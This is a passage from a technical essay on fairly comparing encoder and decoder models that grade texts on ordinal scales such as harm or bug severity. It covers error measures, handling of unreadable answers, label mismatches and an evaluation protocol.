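| True level | Encoder's score | Encoder, rounded | Decoder's level |
|---|---|---|---|
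| 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.3 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 3 | 3 |
| **Mean absolute error** | 0.325 | 0 | 0.25 |
| **Mean squared error** | 0.108 | 0 | 0.25 |

The decoder has a lower mean absolute error than the unrounded encoder, but the unrounded encoder has a lower squared error because squaring shrinks its many small errors. Decimals can also make the encoder look better on absolute error. For example, a score of 1.4 for a moderate text (level 2) has an error of 0.6, but the label it rounds to has an error of 1.

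A sign of this mistake is that one model has the better MAE and the other has the better confusion matrix. Zhang and colleagues avoided it in their clock-drawing study by rounding the regression output to a whole score before calculating any error. Fitted thresholds can also convert the output to whole scores. For a fair comparison under MAE, the decoder should predict its median level. *Noncrossing Ordinal Classification* (2015) treats the choice between the median and the most probable level as the basic difference between ordinal and ordinary classification. If users will see the decimals, for example as a risk score, the evaluator should compare the encoder's unrounded score with the decoder's mean level, which is also a decimal.

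### Answers that no rule can read

A decoder that writes its answer may write something other than a level, so the evaluator's code needs a rule for such answers. Kanatov, Bayan and Boranbayev (2026), in *Bug Severity Classification with Fine-Tuned Open LLMs*, compared 11 classifiers that graded software bug reports as trivial, minor, major or critical. Their code first looked for the requested format. If that failed, it searched the whole answer for each level's name in the order critical, major, minor, trivial, and recorded the first one it found. If it found none, it recorded "minor".

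Under these rules, an answer such as "not critical, I'd call this minor" counts as critical. An answer of "high" or "blocker" counts as minor, as does an empty reply or a failed request. The two prompted decoders, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, ended up with 1,276 and 1,353 "minor" labels on 2,000 reports, although only 491 of the reports were minor. Kanatov and colleagues did not store the raw answers, so they cannot say how many of these labels came from the models' answers and how many from the default. They disclose this, and also that an earlier scoring routine, in the thesis behind the study, added invented correct predictions before calculating the scores. There were a quarter as many of these as real predictions, which would have raised an accuracy of 0.53 to 0.62. The paper replaces all the affected numbers.

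Replacing unreadable answers with a default label in the middle of the scale gives a decoder credit for failing. On a balanced four-level test, a decoder that never produced a readable answer would get an accuracy of 0.25 and an MAE of 1.0 from the "minor" default, the same as the best constant answer. Dropping the unreadable answers can also make the comparison unfair. If a decoder refuses to grade the most violent texts and those answers are dropped, the encoder is still scored on the hardest items but the decoder is not.

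The evaluator should restrict the decoder's output to the names of the levels where the software allows it, store every raw answer, and report the share that are unreadable. The evaluator should score each unreadable answer as the level that the finished system would act on. For example, if the filter would pass a message whenever the judge fails, the failure counts as "none". If nobody has decided what the system will do, the evaluator can calculate a worst case by giving each failure the level furthest from the truth. On a balanced four-level test, this adds an average of 2.5 levels of error per failure, so a failure rate of 5% can add at most 0.125 to the MAE.

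### Unequal training, and labels for the wrong text

Many comparisons test an encoder trained on thousands of labelled examples against a decoder given only a prompt. In the clock-drawing study, which did this, adding scored drawings to GPT-5's prompt closed most of the gap. Fine-tuning teaches a model how strict the annotators were and where they drew the lines between levels, which a short prompt can't fully convey.

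Kanatov and colleagues ran both decoders with and without fine-tuning on 16,000 reports. They trained the encoder, CodeBERT, which has 125 million parameters, on the same reports.

| Model | Macro F1 | Critical reports found | Time per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT, fine-tuned | 0.518 | 47% | 0.05 s |
| Llama 3 8B, prompted | 0.305 | 16% | 1.37 s |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | 0.526 | 36% | 1.31 s |
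| Qwen 2.5 7B, prompted | 0.321 | 13% | 1.54 s |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, fine-tuned | 0.485 | 69% | 1.35 s |

The encoder, CodeBERT, seems to outperform the prompted decoders easily. Fine-tuned Llama 3 scores 0.007 higher than CodeBERT, with a paired interval from −0.017 to 0.032. Of the 654 reports that only one of the two labelled correctly, Llama labelled 336 correctly and CodeBERT 318. Llama's gain over prompting can't be attributed to fine-tuning alone, because the prompted and fine-tuned runs also used different model versions, software and output limits. To isolate the effect of fine-tuning, Kanatov and colleagues propose running one model in four ways: prompted, prompted with the output restricted to the four labels, prompted with examples under the same restriction, and fine-tuned under the same restriction.

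The near tie also depends on the test set, which held equal numbers of each level. When Kanatov and colleagues reweighted the results to the natural mix of reports, they estimated a macro F1 of 0.517 for Llama and 0.462 for CodeBERT. Reading every report that Llama labelled major or critical would catch 95% of the critical ones, but would mean reading 57% of all reports. For CodeBERT, the figures are 84% and 47%. Because the comparison used hard labels, it could not show which model catches more critical reports for the same number of reports read. Graded scores would allow that comparison.

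A comparison can also go wrong when the labels describe a different text from the one the models read. Jeon and colleagues took their test labels from the two benchmarks, which label prompts, not replies. Each prompt produced up to 32 replies (four chatbots, four attacks and two temperature settings), which all share its label. If a chatbot politely refuses a dangerous request, the label can still be "harmful", and a judge that correctly calls the refusal safe is marked wrong. A model that only recognises dangerous topics would score well on these labels.

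It's unclear how much this affects the results. Only about 4.8% of the replies counted as harmful, which is oddly low for labels taken from prompts written to provoke harm, and the paper elsewhere calls the labels human-adjudicated. The benchmarks also favored the AILuminate judge, which came first, because it follows the official grading procedure of the benchmark that supplied 1,200 of the 1,400 prompts.

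An evaluator can test for the problem with a baseline that reads only the prompt. If this baseline scores nearly as well as the models that read the reply, the labels don't test how well a model judges replies. The fix is to have people label the replies, or at least a sample of them. Confidence intervals should also come from resampling whole prompts, since 32 replies with one label carry much less information than 32 independent items.

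### What fairer comparisons found

Before Weller and colleagues built their paired models, people who compared encoders with decoders had to use models that differed in size, architecture, training data and training recipe. Other researchers have made the comparison fair by training both kinds of model from scratch.

In *Generative or Discriminative?*, Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025) compared five kinds of text classifier on nine data sets. The first was an encoder with a softmax head. The second was a decoder that reads each candidate label before the text and picks the label that makes the text most probable. The third was a variant of this decoder that reads the text first and then predicts the label in one step, as a prompted decoder does. The other two were a masked language model, which fills in a hidden label word, and a diffusion model, which restores masked text step by step. The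 models had 1, 6 or 12 layers and were trained on anywhere from 128 examples to the full data set, with three random seeds per setting.

On SST-5, a set of film-review sentences rated on five levels, the 12-layer encoder and the masked model both had low absolute and squared errors when trained on all 8,544 training sentences. The encoder's probabilities were well calibrated at every training size, while the masked model needed most of the data to match it. With few examples, the large label-first decoder and the diffusion model beat the encoder on F1 across the data sets, and the label-first decoder was better calibrated than the one-step variant on seven of nine data sets. The ordinal measures improved a lot from 1 to 6 layers and hardly at all from 6 to 12.

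Kasa and colleagues also measured how often the class probabilities have a single peak, reasoning that a model shouldn't give high probabilities to both "very positive" and "very negative" for the same review. Over 80% of the encoder's and the masked model's predictions had a single peak. This is a weak test of quality, because the probabilities should have two peaks when a message could be either a joke or a real threat.

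The study provides little evidence about the models that most teams would use. None of its models were pre-trained, and the encoder had no regression head. Training lengths also differed. The encoder made 30 passes over the data, while the decoders made up to 100, with early stopping.

Akhauri, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Regression Language Models for Code*, tested the regression head directly. Their models read a text description of a neural network and predict how accurate that network will be after training. One model had four encoder layers and a regression head trained on squared error. The other had two encoder layers and two decoder layers, and wrote its prediction digit by digit. On 512 test networks, the rank correlation with the true accuracies was:

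| Output | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|
| Regression head, original targets | 0.478 |
| Regression head, targets rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | 0.717 |
| Decoder writing digits | 0.800 |

The training data came from three collections of networks with very different target values, roughly 80 to 100 in one, about 50 in another and 0 to 1 in the third. Squared error on the original values mostly reflects the collections with large values, so the regression head learned little about the rest. Rescaling each collection reduced the head's deficit relative to the decoder from 0.322 to 0.083.

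The remaining gap is probably too large to be explained by which 512 networks were in the test, but it may not carry over to harm levels, because the targets were precise measurements rather than human labels, the decoder had its own encoder layers to read the input, and rank correlation ignores errors of scale. Su and Lease found the opposite when they used a more elaborate head, which beat regression-aware decoding on overall error. The quality of the head and the preparation of the targets seem to matter at least as much as the choice between a head and a decoder.

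### A protocol for comparing the two models

Each measure should receive the same kind of input from both models. In the table, *s* is the encoder's score and *p*ₖ is the decoder's probability for level *k*.

| Measure | Input from the encoder | Input from the decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Confusion matrix, accuracy, MAE, macro MAE | number of fitted thresholds that *s* reaches | number of cuts at which P(at least *k*) passes its fitted threshold |
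| ROC and precision-recall curves at each cut | *s* | log odds of "at least *k*" |
| One ranking for the whole scale | *s* | mean level, Σ *k* × *p*ₖ |
| Log loss and calibration | class probabilities from an ordered logit | recalibrated class probabilities |

The steps are then:

1. Before running either model, write down the levels, the cuts that trigger a real decision, the main measure, and the largest false positive rate or lowest precision that the team can accept.
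2. Give both models the same texts. Check that each reference label describes the text that the models grade, remove duplicates, and keep texts by one author or from one prompt in the same split.
3. Decide whether the question is about designs or about products. To compare designs, fine-tune both models on the same examples with several random seeds, choose models of similar size and pre-training, and rescale the regression targets. To compare products, a prompted decoder is a fair entrant, but the report should say that the encoder had training labels and the decoder did not.
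4. Run the decoder with its output restricted to the level names. Store the raw answer and the unrounded log-probability of every level, along with the encoder's unrounded score. Count the unreadable answers and give them the level that the finished system would act on.
5. Fit the conversions for both models on the same validation texts. This covers the thresholds, the encoder's ordered logit and a decoder correction with a similar number of parameters. Then freeze them.
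6. On the test set, print both row-normalised confusion matrices with counts, and calculate MAE and macro MAE from whole levels. Include the best constant answer and, if several people labelled the texts, a held-out human rater.
7. Draw the ROC and precision-recall curves for each cut, with both models on the same axes, and calculate average precision with the step formula. If one model returns only labels, draw it as points and read off the other model's recall at the same false positive rates.
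8. Calculate the decoder's AUROC at each cut a second time, ranking by its mean level. If the log odds do clearly better, the separate class probabilities hold information that a single score can't express, such as the small chance that an apparent joke is a threat. If the two agree, the decoder's probabilities are acting as one score, and the encoder gives up nothing by returning a single number.
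9. For each measure, report the difference between the models with a paired bootstrap interval, resampling whole authors or prompts. Repeat the calculation with weights for the mix of levels expected in use, because a tie on a balanced test can turn into a lead for one model at natural frequencies.
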